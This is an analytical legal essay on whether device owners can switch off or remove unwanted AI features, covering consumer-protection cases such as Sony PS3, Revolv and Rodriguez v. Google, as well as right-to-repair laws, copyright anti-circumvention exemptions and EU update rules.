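In the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit's *In re Sony PS3 "Other OS" Litigation* (2014), three judges revived part of the case:

| Claim | Ruling | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Express warranty | Dismissed | Sony had spoken of a ten-year life for the console, not for the feature, and its licence terms warned that updates might remove functions |
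| Implied warranty | Dismissed | The owners had not argued that running Linux was an ordinary purpose of a games console |
| Computer fraud | Dismissed | The owners had installed the update themselves |
| Misrepresentation and false advertising | Revived | Buyers said they had relied on Sony's advertising and paid more because of it |
| Unfair business practice | Revived | Owners could not reasonably avoid the harm, since refusing the update would have cost them the network |

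Seeborg reasoned that Sony had taken nothing away because owners could refuse the update. The appeal judges disagreed, and treated the penalty for refusing as a reason why the practice might be unfair. But they were only deciding whether the case could continue, so they assumed that the owners' allegations were true, and their decision does not bind other courts.

The parties settled before a trial could test those allegations. According to Truth in Advertising, a US consumer organisation, their first proposed settlement offered $55 to people who had used Linux on the console and $9 to others who had relied on the feature or suffered from the update. A judge rejected that settlement in January 2017. On June 8, 2018, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the US District Court for the Northern District of California approved a new one in her order in *In re Sony PS3 "Other OS" Litigation*. Sony paid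 $3.75 million, of which $1.25 million went to the owners' lawyers for fees and costs. Each valid claim could bring up to $65.

Sony admitted nothing, and members of the class gave up any claim about whether the licence terms allow Sony to remove functions, so eight years of litigation ended without an answer to that question.

### The Revolv hub

Revolv's hub went on sale in about September 2013 for $299. It let owners control lights, locks and thermostats from different brands with one app, which worked through a server Revolv ran. Nest, Google's smart-home company, bought Revolv in October 2014 and stopped selling the hub, but kept the server running. In February 2016 Nest announced that from May 15 "your Revolv hub and app will no longer work".

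The announcement attracted little attention until April 4, when Arlo Gilbert, an owner who used the hub to run lights and a music system, attacked the decision in a widely read post. Nest then told Fortune (2016) that it would work with customers "on a case-by-case basis", possibly including compensation. Within a couple of weeks, Nest was offering everyone a full refund. Perzanowski (2016), in *FTC's Revolv investigation*, guessed that the agency's inquiry was a major reason for this change.

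FTC staff investigated whether the shutdown was an unfair practice. US law treats a practice as unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by its benefits. In a closing letter of July 7, 2016, the staff wrote that reasonable consumers would not expect the hubs to become unusable because of the company's own actions (FTC, 2016). They cited an older case against Orkin, a pest control company that had sold "lifetime" guarantees at a fixed annual fee and then raised the fee.

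The staff nevertheless closed the investigation because Revolv had sold few units and Nest was refunding the full price. They added that closing it was not a finding that Nest had obeyed the law. The letter is useful to owners as a warning to other companies, but Nest did not have to restart the server or release the software owners would have needed to run their own.

Revolv is also an extreme case, because the hub stopped working altogether. An unwanted AI feature usually leaves the rest of the device usable, so its owner would find it much harder to show a substantial injury.

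### How long makers say they will support a product

Buyers could avoid some of these losses if they knew in advance how long a maker would support a device. In September and October 2024, FTC staff checked whether they could find out. For FTC's *Smart Device Makers' Failure to Provide Updates May Leave You Smarting* (2024), they chose 184 connected products in 64 categories, from smartphones and televisions to toothbrushes and grills. They then spent up to three minutes on each product's page looking for a support period or end date, and up to three more searching with Google:

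| Where staff looked | Found a period or end date | Found none |
|---|---|---|
| The maker's product page | 21 | 163 |
| A Google search | 60 | 124 |
| Either of the two | 64 | 120 |

The last row follows from the other figures, because the search found information for 43 products whose own pages lacked it. For 30 of them, it was elsewhere on the maker's website, often on a help page.

Even published promises were unreliable. Two product pages promised "lifetime" support, but other pages on the makers' websites listed a 2028 end date for one product and showed that security updates for the other had stopped in 2021. For another device, Google's AI summary gave a support period of three to six months, which was actually the battery life.

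A determined buyer could have found more without the three-minute limit. Staff also didn't open linked manuals, warranties or terms of use. On the other hand, they took many of the products from lists of recommended devices, and those products probably come from better-known makers than the average connected gadget. They left out computers and tablets, so the results don't cover Windows or Mac laptops.

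FTC staff suggested that hiding the support period could break the law. It could be deceptive if the maker had led buyers to expect a longer life, and unfair if the end of support caused harm that buyers could not avoid. Staff also thought it might violate the federal warranty statute when a product comes with a written warranty.

But a buyer who knows the support period can tell only how long updates will continue, not whether they will remove functions or add an assistant. Someone who wants no new AI features might even prefer a device whose feature updates end soon, as long as the maker keeps fixing security flaws.

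### Off settings that makers withdrew

Sony and Nest removed functions that owners used, whereas Amazon removed a setting that stopped its Echo speakers from sending recordings of spoken commands to its servers. The setting, "Do Not Send Voice Recordings", processed the commands on the device instead.

In March 2025 Amazon emailed owners who had the setting on that it would stop working on March 28. Jackson (2025) reported in *Do You Hear What I Hear?* that every recording would then go to Amazon's cloud. The email went out on March 14, giving owners two weeks' notice, according to Popular Science's *Alexa is about to send everything you tell it to Amazon*.

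In a statement quoted in BGR's *You Can No Longer Stop Alexa From Sending Voice Recordings To Amazon*, Amazon said it made the change to focus on the privacy controls that customers use most and that work well with generative AI, which relies on its cloud. The setting had existed on only three Echo models, for owners in the United States who used English, so few people could have used it. The statement is still important evidence because Amazon acknowledged withdrawing an off setting partly to suit its new AI features.

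Owners could still tell Amazon not to save their recordings, but this is a weaker protection because the recording leaves the house and Amazon deletes it later. The Conversation (2025) reported that owners who chose this option would lose Alexa's personalisation features, including, according to Jackson, the function that recognises who is speaking. Owners who wanted nothing sent to Amazon had to stop talking to the speaker.

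Meta made a similar change to its Ray-Ban smart glasses the following month. It emailed owners to say they could no longer stop it from storing voice recordings made after someone says "Hey Meta". Meta keeps the recordings for up to a year and uses them to improve its products. Owners can delete the recordings, or prevent them by turning off the wake phrase and losing voice control.

No court or regulator appears to have ruled on either change. An Echo owner would probably have the stronger claim if Amazon advertised local processing when the owner bought the speaker, because the owner could argue, as Sony's customers did, that the feature was part of what they had paid for.

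### A vacuum cleaner that stopped after its owner blocked it

In 2025 an engineer, Harishankar Narayanan, published an account of what looked like retaliation for blocking a device from sending data. Narayanan noticed that a robot vacuum made by iLife was constantly sending data to a remote server, and blocked the address that received its logs. A few days later the vacuum would not start. A service centre found nothing wrong and returned it, but it failed again after a few days at home. Narayanan eventually took the vacuum apart and reported finding a log entry for a remote command at the time of the failure. Reversing the command's change made the vacuum work again.

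The log entry and the repair are stronger evidence of an outside command than the timing alone, but they come from one owner's investigation of one machine. Even if Narayanan read the log correctly, the command might have been an automatic response to missing data rather than a decision to punish anyone, though the result for the owner would be the same.

Narayanan's account did not lead to a ruling. The FTC staff's reasoning about Revolv would fit the case well, because the company's actions made the device unusable. But an owner who blocks a vacuum's connection may have broken its terms of use, and a maker would surely raise that in its defence.

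### Rodriguez v. Google: data collected with the setting off

Google's setting stayed in place but did not do what users thought it did. The setting was a supplementary part of Google's "Web & App Activity" controls and covered, among other things, what people did in apps that use Google services. After people turned it off, Google kept collecting data about their use of other companies' apps, though it removed the link to their names and accounts. Anibal Rodriguez and others sued in 2020 on behalf of everyone in the United States who had turned the setting off.

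In September 2025 a jury found Google liable for two privacy violations under California law and awarded $425.7 million. It cleared Google of a third claim, under the state's computer fraud statute, and awarded no punitive damages. The users had asked for $31 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google's Trial Loss Shows Distaste of Complicated Privacy Terms*. Fortune (2025) reported that the class covered eight years and about 98 million smartphones, which makes the award about $4 per phone. Other reports count 98 million people with 174 million devices, which makes it about $2.45 per device.

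Google had argued that it told users they could control what it saved in their Google account, and that they should have understood the setting did not cover data stored elsewhere. The jury did not accept this. After the verdict, Google's spokesperson said the decision "misunderstands how our products work".

The users then asked for an order making Google stop collecting the data, delete what it had, and destroy the algorithms and models it had built with it. They also wanted $2.36 billion of Google's profits. On January 30, 2026, Judge Seeborg of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, who had dismissed the Sony case in 2011, refused both requests in *Rodriguez v. Google LLC*. Google had done wrong by collecting data after saying that it would not, but collecting the data was not illegal in itself.

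Google had also changed its wording after the trial. The settings page now tells users that Google can collect data not associated with their account "regardless of these settings". The users objected that "can" might suggest that turning the setting off would still stop the collection. Seeborg thought no reasonable person would read it that way, since Google might collect the data or might not, "but either way, the user has no say".

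Seeborg saw no need for an order, partly because Google was unlikely to go back to the old wording. That wording had cost Google more than $400 million, and changing it cost almost nothing. Google could also keep using the data it had already collected, because in his view the damages had paid for that use.

A maker can therefore lose in court for offering an off switch that does not work, which gives it a reason to keep its promises. But it can also comply by promising less. Under the reasoning in this case, a company whose AI model kept running after the owner turned it off could leave the model running and explain that the switch only hides the button.

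Seeborg entered final judgment in March 2026. MLex's *US judge finalizes $425.6m jury verdict against Google* (2026) reported that $247.2 million was awarded to Android users and $178.5 million to users of other phones. Google asked him to set the verdict aside, arguing that collecting data without names cannot be highly offensive. It relied on an appeal decision in favour of Microsoft over similar data. *Google loses a second bid to overturn the $425 million privacy verdict* (Drecksler, 2026) reported Seeborg's answer that nobody had accused Microsoft of misleading people. MediaPost's *Judge Refuses To Toss $425M Privacy Verdict Against Google* (2026) quotes him as saying that "Google took a shot at trial, and it lost". Google has since appealed, as MediaPost's *Google Appeals $425M Privacy Verdict* (2026) reported on September 23, so the outcome is not final.

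### Copilot and Meta AI before regulators

Two regulators have taken up AI features that companies added to products people already used. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission sued Microsoft in October 2025 in a dispute over the price of Microsoft 365, the subscription version of Word, Excel and other programs. A year earlier, Microsoft had added its AI assistant, Copilot, to its household plans and raised their prices. It told subscribers on automatic renewal that they could accept Copilot and pay more, or cancel.

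A third option was a cheaper plan without Copilot. The ACCC alleges that Microsoft hid this plan from about 2.7 million customers, who found out about it only if they started to cancel their subscriptions.

About a week after the suit, Microsoft apologised and offered refunds, according to iTnews' *Microsoft in damage control over Copilot bundling bungle*. It is still contesting the case. In *Necessary Innovation or Hidden Choices?*, the Australian law firm Maddocks reported in July 2026 that Microsoft had filed its defence, and expected the parties to argue over when silence during a sale counts as misleading. No judgment appears to have followed.

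If the ACCC wins, companies selling in Australia will have a strong reason to mention any AI-free plan they offer, but a ruling on misleading conduct would not require them to create one. Subscribers also have a weaker claim than device owners, since they pay for a period of use and can expect the product to change when they renew.

In Italy the dispute is about market power. Meta built its assistant, Meta AI, into the messaging app WhatsApp in March 2025. In July the Italian Competition Authority opened an investigation, saying that Meta might be "imposing" the assistant on its users. EU law forbids companies to abuse a dominant market position, and the regulator considers Meta dominant in consumer messaging apps.

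In October, Meta introduced new WhatsApp business terms that excluded rival AI assistants from the platform. In November, the Italian Competition Authority (2025) widened its investigation to cover these terms and new Meta AI features in the app. In December, it imposed interim measures, which apply until it reaches a final decision (Italian Competition Authority, 2025). Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures* described the new terms as an escalation of the behaviour that had prompted the investigation.

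The European Commission also opened an investigation in December 2025, and in April 2026 it proposed ordering Meta to restore rival assistants' access. It later adopted interim measures to prevent serious harm to competition (European Commission, 2026).

These orders protect companies that want to offer a chatbot in WhatsApp. They do not help users who want no chatbot there, and may even lead to more chatbots. The original complaint was that Meta put its assistant in front of users who had not asked for it. That is closer to the concern of owners who want an off switch, but the Italian authority does not appear to have made a final decision on it. Competition law also applies only to companies with a dominant position, so it would not cover a small television maker that did the same thing.

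### Licence terms against ownership of the hardware

Makers rely first on the terms that owners accept. Sony had warned that updates "may cause some loss of functionality", and the appeal judges used that warning against the owners. Google won a similar argument in August 2026 over Google Apps, online office tools that it had given some users for free from 2006 until 2022. Cooley, the law firm that represented Google, announced in *Google Secures Summary Judgment in Apps Class Action* (2026) that the judge found the contract allowed Google to end the free version and that doing so was not unfair under California law.

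Google Apps was a free service, though, and its users had bought no hardware. People who pay $299 for a hub have more reason to expect it to keep working. Owners also usually first see the terms when they turn on a device they have already paid for. They can't negotiate, and must either accept the terms or return the device. Crootof warns that a clause reserving the right to change anything can make it look as if owners agreed to almost any later change.

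The Ninth Circuit's decision limits this defence. The judges rejected the warranty claims partly because of the licence terms, but allowed the advertising claims to continue. A company that advertises a feature may therefore be unable to rely on its terms when it removes that feature. EU contract law deals with such changes more directly, and repair statutes give some owners other ways to keep a device working.

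Makers also argue that old functions are expensive to keep. A maker has to test each one against every new update and fix any security faults in it, even if hardly anyone uses it. PlayStation 3 owners alleged that Sony had really removed Linux to save money, and the settlement left that unresolved. Even if they were right, saving money can be a fair reason to drop something that few people use, and lower costs can benefit other customers. An old function can also put everyone at risk if attackers can get in through it.

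This argument is strong for Revolv, whose server cost money every month. It is weaker for the refund, because Nest bought the company knowing that customers had paid for the hubs. It is weaker still for an off switch that only keeps a program from starting. Maintaining the switch costs something, but using it means the maker has less software to run, which for cloud features would save money on servers.

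Owners respond by pointing to what they expected when they bought the product. Consumers "generally expect that the things they buy will work and keep working", as the FTC wrote after the Revolv case. Sony's customers based a legal claim on that expectation, citing particular advertisements and a higher price. Many people who refuse AI features could not do the same. Someone who bought an iPhone 15 Pro in 2023 bought it before Apple Intelligence existed, so the master switch cannot have been a reason to buy it. This owner could say only that the phone had no such features at the time. Courts have dealt mostly with makers that took something away, and an owner who complains about an added feature would have to show harm, such as lost storage space or a shorter battery life.

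The remedies also don't suit these owners well. Sony's customers could claim up to $65, Revolv's got their $299 back, and Google's users may get a few dollars each. Someone who wants an assistant gone from a phone wants a court to order the company to switch it off permanently. The users in *Rodriguez* asked for that kind of order and did not get it.

Makers may not be able to argue that owners chose to install an update if it installed automatically. Seeborg and the appeal judges rejected the computer fraud claim because Sony's customers had chosen to install the update, and Seeborg noted that nobody accused Sony of hiding what it would do. Sony had announced the removal on its blog three days ahead and listed what owners would lose by refusing the update. Chrome's users got no such notice before Gemini Nano arrived, and the iPhone owner who woke up to message summaries had not chosen them.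 In a similar case today, the maker would have to argue that leaving automatic updates on is consent to whatever they contain.

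## Right-to-repair laws and the ban on breaking software locks

Some owners who sued over lost functions got money, but no court gave them the means to change the software themselves. Right-to-repair laws look more promising because they require makers to help owners and independent shops work on devices, but they help someone who wants to remove an AI feature only if "repair" includes disabling something that works as the maker intended. Many devices also have a software lock that stops the owner from changing or replacing the software. In the United States, breaking such a lock can be illegal even on one's own device.

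### What makers have to provide

The EU's repair directive (2024/1799) has applied since July 31, 2026, through national laws that each member state had to pass. According to the European Commission, makers of listed products, such as fridges and smartphones, must repair them within a reasonable time and for a reasonable price. The list also includes tablets and televisions, but the adopted version leaves out laptops and smart speakers. Makers that sell spare parts and tools must charge prices that do not deter repair, according to the European Parliament's *Common rules promoting the repair of goods*. They may not use contract terms, hardware or software to impede repair, unless "legitimate and objective factors" justify it.

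Right-to-repair laws in the United States come from the states. California's has applied since July 2024, Oregon's since January 2025, Washington's law and Colorado's law on consumer electronics since January 2026, and Texas's since September 2026. They cover different devices, but all require makers to supply owners and independent shops with parts, tools and manuals. According to the Repair Association, which campaigns for such laws, Oregon's requires makers to supply the parts that wear out or break, special tools for diagnosis and repair, and full instructions.

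Oregon, Colorado and Washington also limit parts pairing, in which a maker uses software to recognise each component by a unique identifier. A phone can then reject a working replacement screen because the screen's identifier is unfamiliar. Oregon was the first state to limit this practice, according to Consumer Reports' *Oregon Governor signs landmark right to repair bill into law*. The Oregon Legislature's *Senate Bill 1596* (2024) bars makers from using pairing to stop a working part from functioning, reduce the device's performance, or display misleading warnings that the owner cannot immediately dismiss.

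This rule is the part of the repair laws closest to the dispute over AI features, because it restricts what a maker's software may do to a device after the sale. But it applies only when someone has replaced a part. It lets an Oregon owner complain if their phone turns off automatic brightness after they fit a new screen, but it doesn't cover an unwanted assistant on a phone that still has its original screen.

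The tools that right-to-repair laws require makers to supply would not be much help to an owner who wants to switch off an AI assistant permanently, because service software typically reinstalls the maker's current system, which includes the assistant.

### Whether disabling counts as repair

The EU directive applies "in the event of a defect of the goods", under its first article (reproduced in *Right to repair* by GZS, the Slovenian chamber of commerce). The EU's ecodesign regulation, adopted the same month, defines repair as returning a defective product to "a condition where it fulfils its intended purpose". A US federal exemption that lets people break software locks to repair consumer devices defines repair as restoring a device to the "state of working in accordance with its original specifications", including any changes to those specifications "authorized for that device" (Federal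 Register, 2024).

If a phone's assistant works properly and the owner wants to remove it, neither the EU nor the US definition of repair applies. The EU definition covers only defective products, and the US definition covers only devices that no longer meet their specifications.

The owner has a better argument if the maker added the assistant later. A phone sold in 2023 had no such feature, so removing it would seem to restore the original specifications. But the US definition also covers authorized changes to those specifications, which surely include the maker's own signed updates. In Europe the owner could argue that a phone's purpose is to make calls, send messages and run apps, all of which it does without an assistant. Even if that is true, it shows only that the assistant is unnecessary, not that the phone is defective.

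Repair laws apply if the AI assistant drains the battery or crashes the phone. But the maker can comply by supplying an assistant that works properly, which doesn't help an owner who wants to switch it off.

US federal law gives people more freedom to break software locks on vehicles than on consumer devices. The exemption for cars, boats and farm vehicles covers "diagnosis, repair, or lawful modification" of a function, while the exemption for repairing consumer devices does not mention modification. Removing a working AI assistant from a dashboard could count as modification, as long as the assistant does not run through a separate subscription service.

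### The ban on breaking locks

Congress passed section 1201 of the copyright statute in 1998, mainly to protect films, music and software from piracy. It forbids people to "circumvent", or get around, a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. *Unbalanced Interests*, from the Engelberg Center at New York University, explains that circumvention is a violation in addition to any copyright infringement. Someone who copies a protected DVD and sells the copies breaks the law twice, by copying the film and by breaking the lock.

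An owner who deletes an assistant has no interest in copying it, so breaking the lock may be the only violation. US courts disagree about whether that matters. In 2004 the Federal Circuit held, in a case about garage door remotes, that section 1201 covers only lock-breaking that has a reasonable connection to copyright infringement. In 2010 the Ninth Circuit rejected that limit in a case about software that played the game World of Warcraft automatically. The Ninth Circuit's rulings bind federal courts in California, Oregon and Washington, three of the states with repair laws. A company can claim between $200 and $2,500 for each act of breaking a lock without proving any loss.

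Every three years the Librarian of Congress, advised by the head of the US Copyright Office, can exempt certain uses from the ban. People who want an exemption have to show that the ban will probably prevent them from using a type of work in a lawful way. The current exemptions took effect on October 28, 2024, and several cover devices that now come with AI features:

| Device | Breaking the lock to run other software | Breaking the lock to remove software |
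|---|---|---|
| Phones and tablets | Allowed | Allowed |
| Voice assistant devices, such as smart speakers | Allowed | Allowed |
| Televisions and streaming boxes | Allowed | Not mentioned |
| Routers and similar network devices | Allowed | Not mentioned |

For phones and voice assistants, the rule allows people to break a lock "to permit removal of software". The wording does not require the software to be faulty, so a working assistant qualifies. Of these laws, this rule gives the clearest right to remove an AI feature.

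The rule for televisions lacks those words. It covers unlocking for the "sole purpose" of making other applications work with the television's own programs. An owner could install a different home screen that happens to have no Copilot tile, but would have a weak case if the real aim was to remove the tile. When the Librarian renewed these exemptions, the accompanying explanation described all four, including the one for televisions, as letting people run or "remove software applications". Television owners could cite that explanation, but a court would normally follow the rule rather than a summary of it.

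The exemption for phones and tablets doesn't cover Windows laptops and Macs, because it applies only to devices with an operating system designed mainly for mobile use. Owners of these computers often need it less, because an administrator can usually change more of the system without breaking a lock.

Even for phones, the exemption does not cover every way of switching off an AI feature. It clearly covers removing a program, and it probably covers deleting model weights, although someone could argue that a file of numbers is data rather than software. It does not mention switching off a program that stays installed. In its comments for the 2018 round, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, proposed somewhat wider wording that would also have let people unlock devices "to enable or disable hardware features" (EFF, 2017). This might have helped an owner who wanted to turn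 off a speaker's microphone, but the 2024 text does not contain those words.

The exemption also does not prevent the software from returning. If the next update reinstalls the assistant, the owner may lawfully break the lock again, but the maker has done nothing wrong by restoring it.

### A right without the tools

Section 1201 separately bans making, selling or offering tools and services that break access locks. The earlier Federal Register rule, *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems for Access Control* (2021), explains that the Librarian has no authority to exempt anyone from this ban. The exemptions therefore cover only the act of unlocking.

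This makes the right much less useful than it looks. Very few owners could unlock a phone without help, because they would have to find a flaw in its security and write a program that exploits it. Everyone else needs a program from somebody who may be breaking the law by distributing it. A repair shop that charged to remove assistants would take the same risk, because the ban also covers services.

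Section 1201 has a permanent exception for programmers who study software to make their own programs work with it, and they may share what they need for that purpose. Volunteers have published tools for unlocking phones for years, and this exception may protect some of them. The exception fits a tool for removing an assistant poorly, since such a tool doesn't make programs work together. A company with lawyers and insurance is therefore unlikely to sell one, so owners have to rely on volunteers.

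The ban on tools has a reasonable purpose, because a program that unlocks a phone so that its owner can delete an assistant usually also lets the phone run pirated apps, and the seller cannot control how buyers use it. Congress could address this by allowing tools for exempted uses and punishing sellers who promote them for piracy. EFF has long argued that section 1201 gives manufacturers and film studios too much control over products that other people own.

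### The 2027 exemptions

The Copyright Office began the next round in June 2026 and received 43 petitions to renew exemptions. *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One* (Gayed, 2026), a newsletter for investors, reports another 25 petitions for new or wider exemptions. On October 28 the office announced that it intends to recommend renewing all but one of the existing exemptions (U.S. Copyright Office, *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, 2026). The permission to remove software from phones and voice assistants is therefore likely to continue until October 2030.

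The office grouped the requests for new exemptions and the one contested renewal into ten classes. Gayed reports that one class would allow people to unlock smart televisions to remove automatic content recognition, the tracking software that Anselmi and colleagues tested. Television owners would gain the right to remove this software for the first time. *Watching the Watchers*, a study of the software, reports that 82 percent of US households have a smart television. But an exemption limited to content recognition would not cover a chatbot or a Copilot tile.

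Supporters of the new classes have until December 7, 2026, to submit evidence. Opponents can reply until February 22, 2027, and supporters can answer them until March 22. The new exemptions would take effect in October 2027.

The exception to the renewals is the exemption for repairing medical devices. On September 1 a federal appeals court rejected two industry groups' challenge to it, and Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Fair Use Repairs On Med Device Software* reports that the judges considered such repairs fair use of the software. Eight weeks later the Copyright Office declined to renew the exemption by its quick procedure, after an association of device makers and Philips submitted new evidence against it. Hospitals and repair companies now have to argue their case again. Owners who rely on an exemption to remove an assistant could face the same problem every three years.

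### Two rulings from the EU's Court of Justice

European law gives people who have lawfully acquired a program some rights to change it, and the EU's Court of Justice has ruled on two of those rights that are relevant to AI features.

The Belgian government's recruitment office used applications built on code from a software company, Top System. When one of the code's functions caused problems, the office decompiled part of the code (translated it back into a form that programmers can read) and disabled the function. Top System sued for copyright infringement. In *Top System v Belgian State* (2021), the court ruled that a lawful buyer may decompile a program to correct errors in it, including by disabling a function that stops an application from working properly.

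The ruling shows that European law can treat disabling a feature as a correction. But the court defined an error as a defect that makes the program malfunction, so an owner who just dislikes an assistant cannot rely on the ruling. The buyer may also do only what the correction requires. A contract may not forbid correction altogether, but it can set conditions, such as requiring the buyer to ask the seller for a fix first. If an assistant crashed the phone's calling app, the owner could have a right to disable the assistant, but keeping it disabled would be harder to defend once the maker had repaired the fault.

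*Sony v Datel* (2024) concerned Datel's software for cheating at games on Sony's portable PlayStation. The software ran alongside a racing game and gave players unlimited use of a speed boost that the game normally limited. It did this by changing values the game had stored in the console's working memory, without changing the game's code. The court ruled that EU copyright protection for computer programs does not cover such values, as long as they do not enable anyone to reproduce the program. Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied the ruling in July 2025, and Sony lost.

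This reasoning does not depend on a software error, so it could also apply to an AI feature that works properly. Suppose a phone keeps a value in working memory that determines whether the assistant may start. A program that holds the value at "no" would change only a variable, which copyright in the phone's software does not protect. However, the ruling does not permit deleting the assistant from the system or rewriting its code.

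An off state of this kind would also be easily undone. A restart clears the working memory, so the program would have to change the value again each time. The maker could store the value elsewhere in its next update. Phones normally prevent one app from reaching another's memory, so the owner might have to break a software lock before the program could work.

EU law on breaking software locks is less strict than section 1201. The 2009 directive on computer programs restricts distributing tools, or holding them for commercial purposes, if their sole intended purpose is to remove a program's protection without permission. It does not forbid owners from breaking such a lock at home. A separate, stricter rule protects films and music, so owners may not break those locks. A tool with several legitimate uses is easier to distribute in the EU than in the United States, because removing locks would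 not be its only purpose.

### Makers' objections

Makers object to repair laws, and even more to unlocking, on three main grounds:

- **Security.** Apple told Oregon's legislators that the limits on parts pairing would force it to accept parts of unknown origin and weaken users' privacy and security. Unlocking raises a greater concern. A locked phone checks at startup that its software is genuine, and someone who disables this check makes it easier for malicious software to take hold.
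- **Safety.** A badly made battery can overheat or catch fire. Oregon's legislators discussed these "thermal events", according to a summary from the Oregon Legislature.
- **Theft.** Pairing makes a stolen phone less valuable as a source of parts, and tools that bypass locks could help thieves resell it whole.

Legislators addressed some of these objections in the laws. The Oregon Legislature's *SB 1596 A Staff Measure Summary* explains that a maker may still use pairing to reduce an overheating battery's functions. California does not require makers to supply tools that would override an owner's anti-theft measures without the owner's permission. The FTC's 2021 report to Congress, *Nixing the Fix*, found "scant evidence" for makers' justifications of repair restrictions, but that finding concerned repair and does not show that unlocking phones is safe.

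The safety and theft objections are weak when applied to removing an AI feature, because deleting a chatbot cannot overheat a battery or help a thief get past an activation lock. The security objection is stronger, because an owner who unlocks a phone to remove an assistant weakens the protection of everything else on it, including messages and banking apps, and may stop receiving security updates. But this risk comes from unlocking the phone, so it is also a reason for makers to provide a setting that removes the assistant without unlocking.

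### The same phone in Oregon and Germany

Suppose two people bought the same model of phone in January 2026, one in Portland and the other in Berlin. The phone has an AI assistant that works as designed, and owners can hide it in the settings but not remove it.

The owner in Portland first asks the maker for help under Oregon's repair law. The maker has to supply parts, tools and manuals for repairs, but nothing needs repairing, and the rule against parts pairing does not apply because nobody has replaced a part. Complaining to the state would achieve little for now, because the maker has not violated the law and Oregon's attorney general can act only on violations from July 1, 2027. The Oregon Legislature's *SB 1596 -7, -9, -10, -12, -15 Staff Measure Summary* gives the same date.

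The federal exemption is more useful because it allows this owner to break the phone's lock to remove the assistant. The Ninth Circuit's strict reading of section 1201 applies in Oregon, so without the exemption the owner could be liable even though removing the assistant doesn't copy anything. The owner still needs a tool, and whoever provides it may be breaking the law. If a volunteer's program works on this model, the owner can remove the assistant, but the maker's updates may then fail to install, or an update may restore the assistant.

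In Berlin, the owner cannot rely on the repair directive or *Top System* either, because the phone has no defect. But if an update in March makes the assistant crash the calling app, the maker must repair the fault, and the owner has a good argument for disabling the assistant until the maker ships a working version in April.

The Berlin owner can also try a program that holds the assistant's setting at "off" in working memory, relying on *Sony v Datel*. If the program needs deeper access than the phone allows, the owner may break the lock at home without violating the EU's rules on software locks, provided the lock does not also protect films or music. Removing the assistant's code from the system is less certain to be lawful, because it changes a copyrighted program and the owner is not correcting an error. The American owner has a clearer right to remove the assistant, while the Berlin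 owner has more freedom to obtain the tools. Neither can require the maker to remove the assistant or keep it off.

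## Laws on updates, defaults and consent

The repair and copyright laws deal with what owners may do to a device themselves. Other laws deal with what the maker does when it sends an update or changes a default. None of those in force in the European Union or the United States gives owners a general right to switch off AI features, but several cover part of the problem:

| Law | What it requires | Whom it binds | Applies from | What it leaves open |
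|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act, Annex I (EU) | Security updates with an opt-out, separate from feature updates "where technically feasible" | Makers of connected devices and software | December 11, 2027 | Whether owners may refuse feature updates |
| Digital Content Directive, Article 19 (EU) | Conditions for changing a service, and a right to end the contract | Suppliers of digital content and services | January 2022 | Software sold as part of a device |
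| Digital Markets Act, Article 6(3) (EU) | Easy removal of apps | Companies the Commission has designated | March 2024 | Functions that are not apps |
| General Data Protection Regulation, Article 7(3) (EU) | Withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it | Anyone relying on consent to use personal data | May 2018 | Features that do not rely on consent |
| ePrivacy Directive, Article 5(3) (EU) | Consent before storing information on a device | Anyone who stores it | May 2011 | Whether a model is part of software the user requested |
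| AI Act, Article 14 (EU) | A way to stop the system | Providers of high-risk AI systems | August 2026, with a delay proposed | Ordinary assistants |
| Digital Fairness Act, Article 17 (EU) | An off switch for features that encourage compulsive use | Companies selling to consumers | Not yet law | Most AI tools on devices |
| Federal Trade Commission Act, Section 5 (US) | No unfair or deceptive practices | Most companies | 1938 | Any duty to offer a switch |

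### Security updates without new features

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security rules for nearly all products that connect to a network, from baby monitors to operating systems. Its first annex makes automatic security updates the default. Makers must also provide "a clear and easy-to-use opt-out mechanism" and let users postpone an update, according to the text reproduced by Springlex (2024). *Recital 56 Automatic security updates* (2024), part of the Act's non-binding preamble, adds that users should be able to approve the installation as a final step.

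This opt-out applies to the security fixes. An owner who uses it gives up protection against known flaws and can still receive AI features through an app update or remote configuration.

One rule in the same annex comes closer than any other provision to what many owners who refuse AI features want. Under the duties for handling vulnerabilities, listed in Danish Standards' *Essential cybersecurity requirements and definitions* (2025), makers must repair vulnerabilities without delay and, "where technically feasible", provide security updates separately from updates that change a product's functions. According to the preamble, users should not have to install new functions just to get the latest fixes.

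However, the binding text requires only that the two updates be separate, not that they be optional. A maker could send them as separate packages on the same night and install both automatically, though the preamble suggests that this would defeat the purpose of separating them.

The Act also does not define "technically feasible". Some makers already separate security updates from feature updates, so they will find it hard to argue that they cannot. In 2023 Apple began sending small security fixes to iPhones between its regular updates. Mozilla publishes a version of Firefox that anyone can install and that receives security fixes for about a year without new features. Technical standards may settle the details, because makers that follow the EU's official standards are presumed to comply. The first standard supporting the Act is already out, according to the European Commission's *First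 European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*.

The largest gap is in Article 13(10). Once a maker has released a substantially changed version of its software, it may fix only the newest version, provided users of older versions can move to it free and without paying to adapt their equipment. If a maker released version 12 of its operating system in 2028 with an assistant that owners cannot turn off, it could then stop fixing version 11. Anyone whose phone can run version 12 would have to accept the assistant to get the fixes. The duty to separate updates would therefore help owners with monthly updates but not with yearly new versions.

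Since September 11, 2026, makers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, and Morrison & Foerster's *Old Products, New Obligations* (2026) points out that this includes products already on the market. The Act's main duties begin on December 11, 2027, and cover a device sold before then only if the maker substantially modifies it afterwards. According to the preamble, a feature update can count as such a modification if it changes what the product is meant to do and adds security risks, for example through a new way to enter data. An assistant that a maker adds in 2028 to a phone sold in 2026 could therefore bring the phone under the main duties, so makers will have a reason to argue that the assistant is a minor change.

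### The right to end a contract

Article 19 of the Digital Content Directive, *Directive (EU) 2019/770* (2019), limits changes to digital services that a company supplies over a period of time, such as an email subscription. *Modifications on the digital content or digital service by the trader* (2021), an academic article, distinguishes Article 19, which applies to changes the company chooses to make, from the company's duties to correct faults and supply updates that keep a service working.

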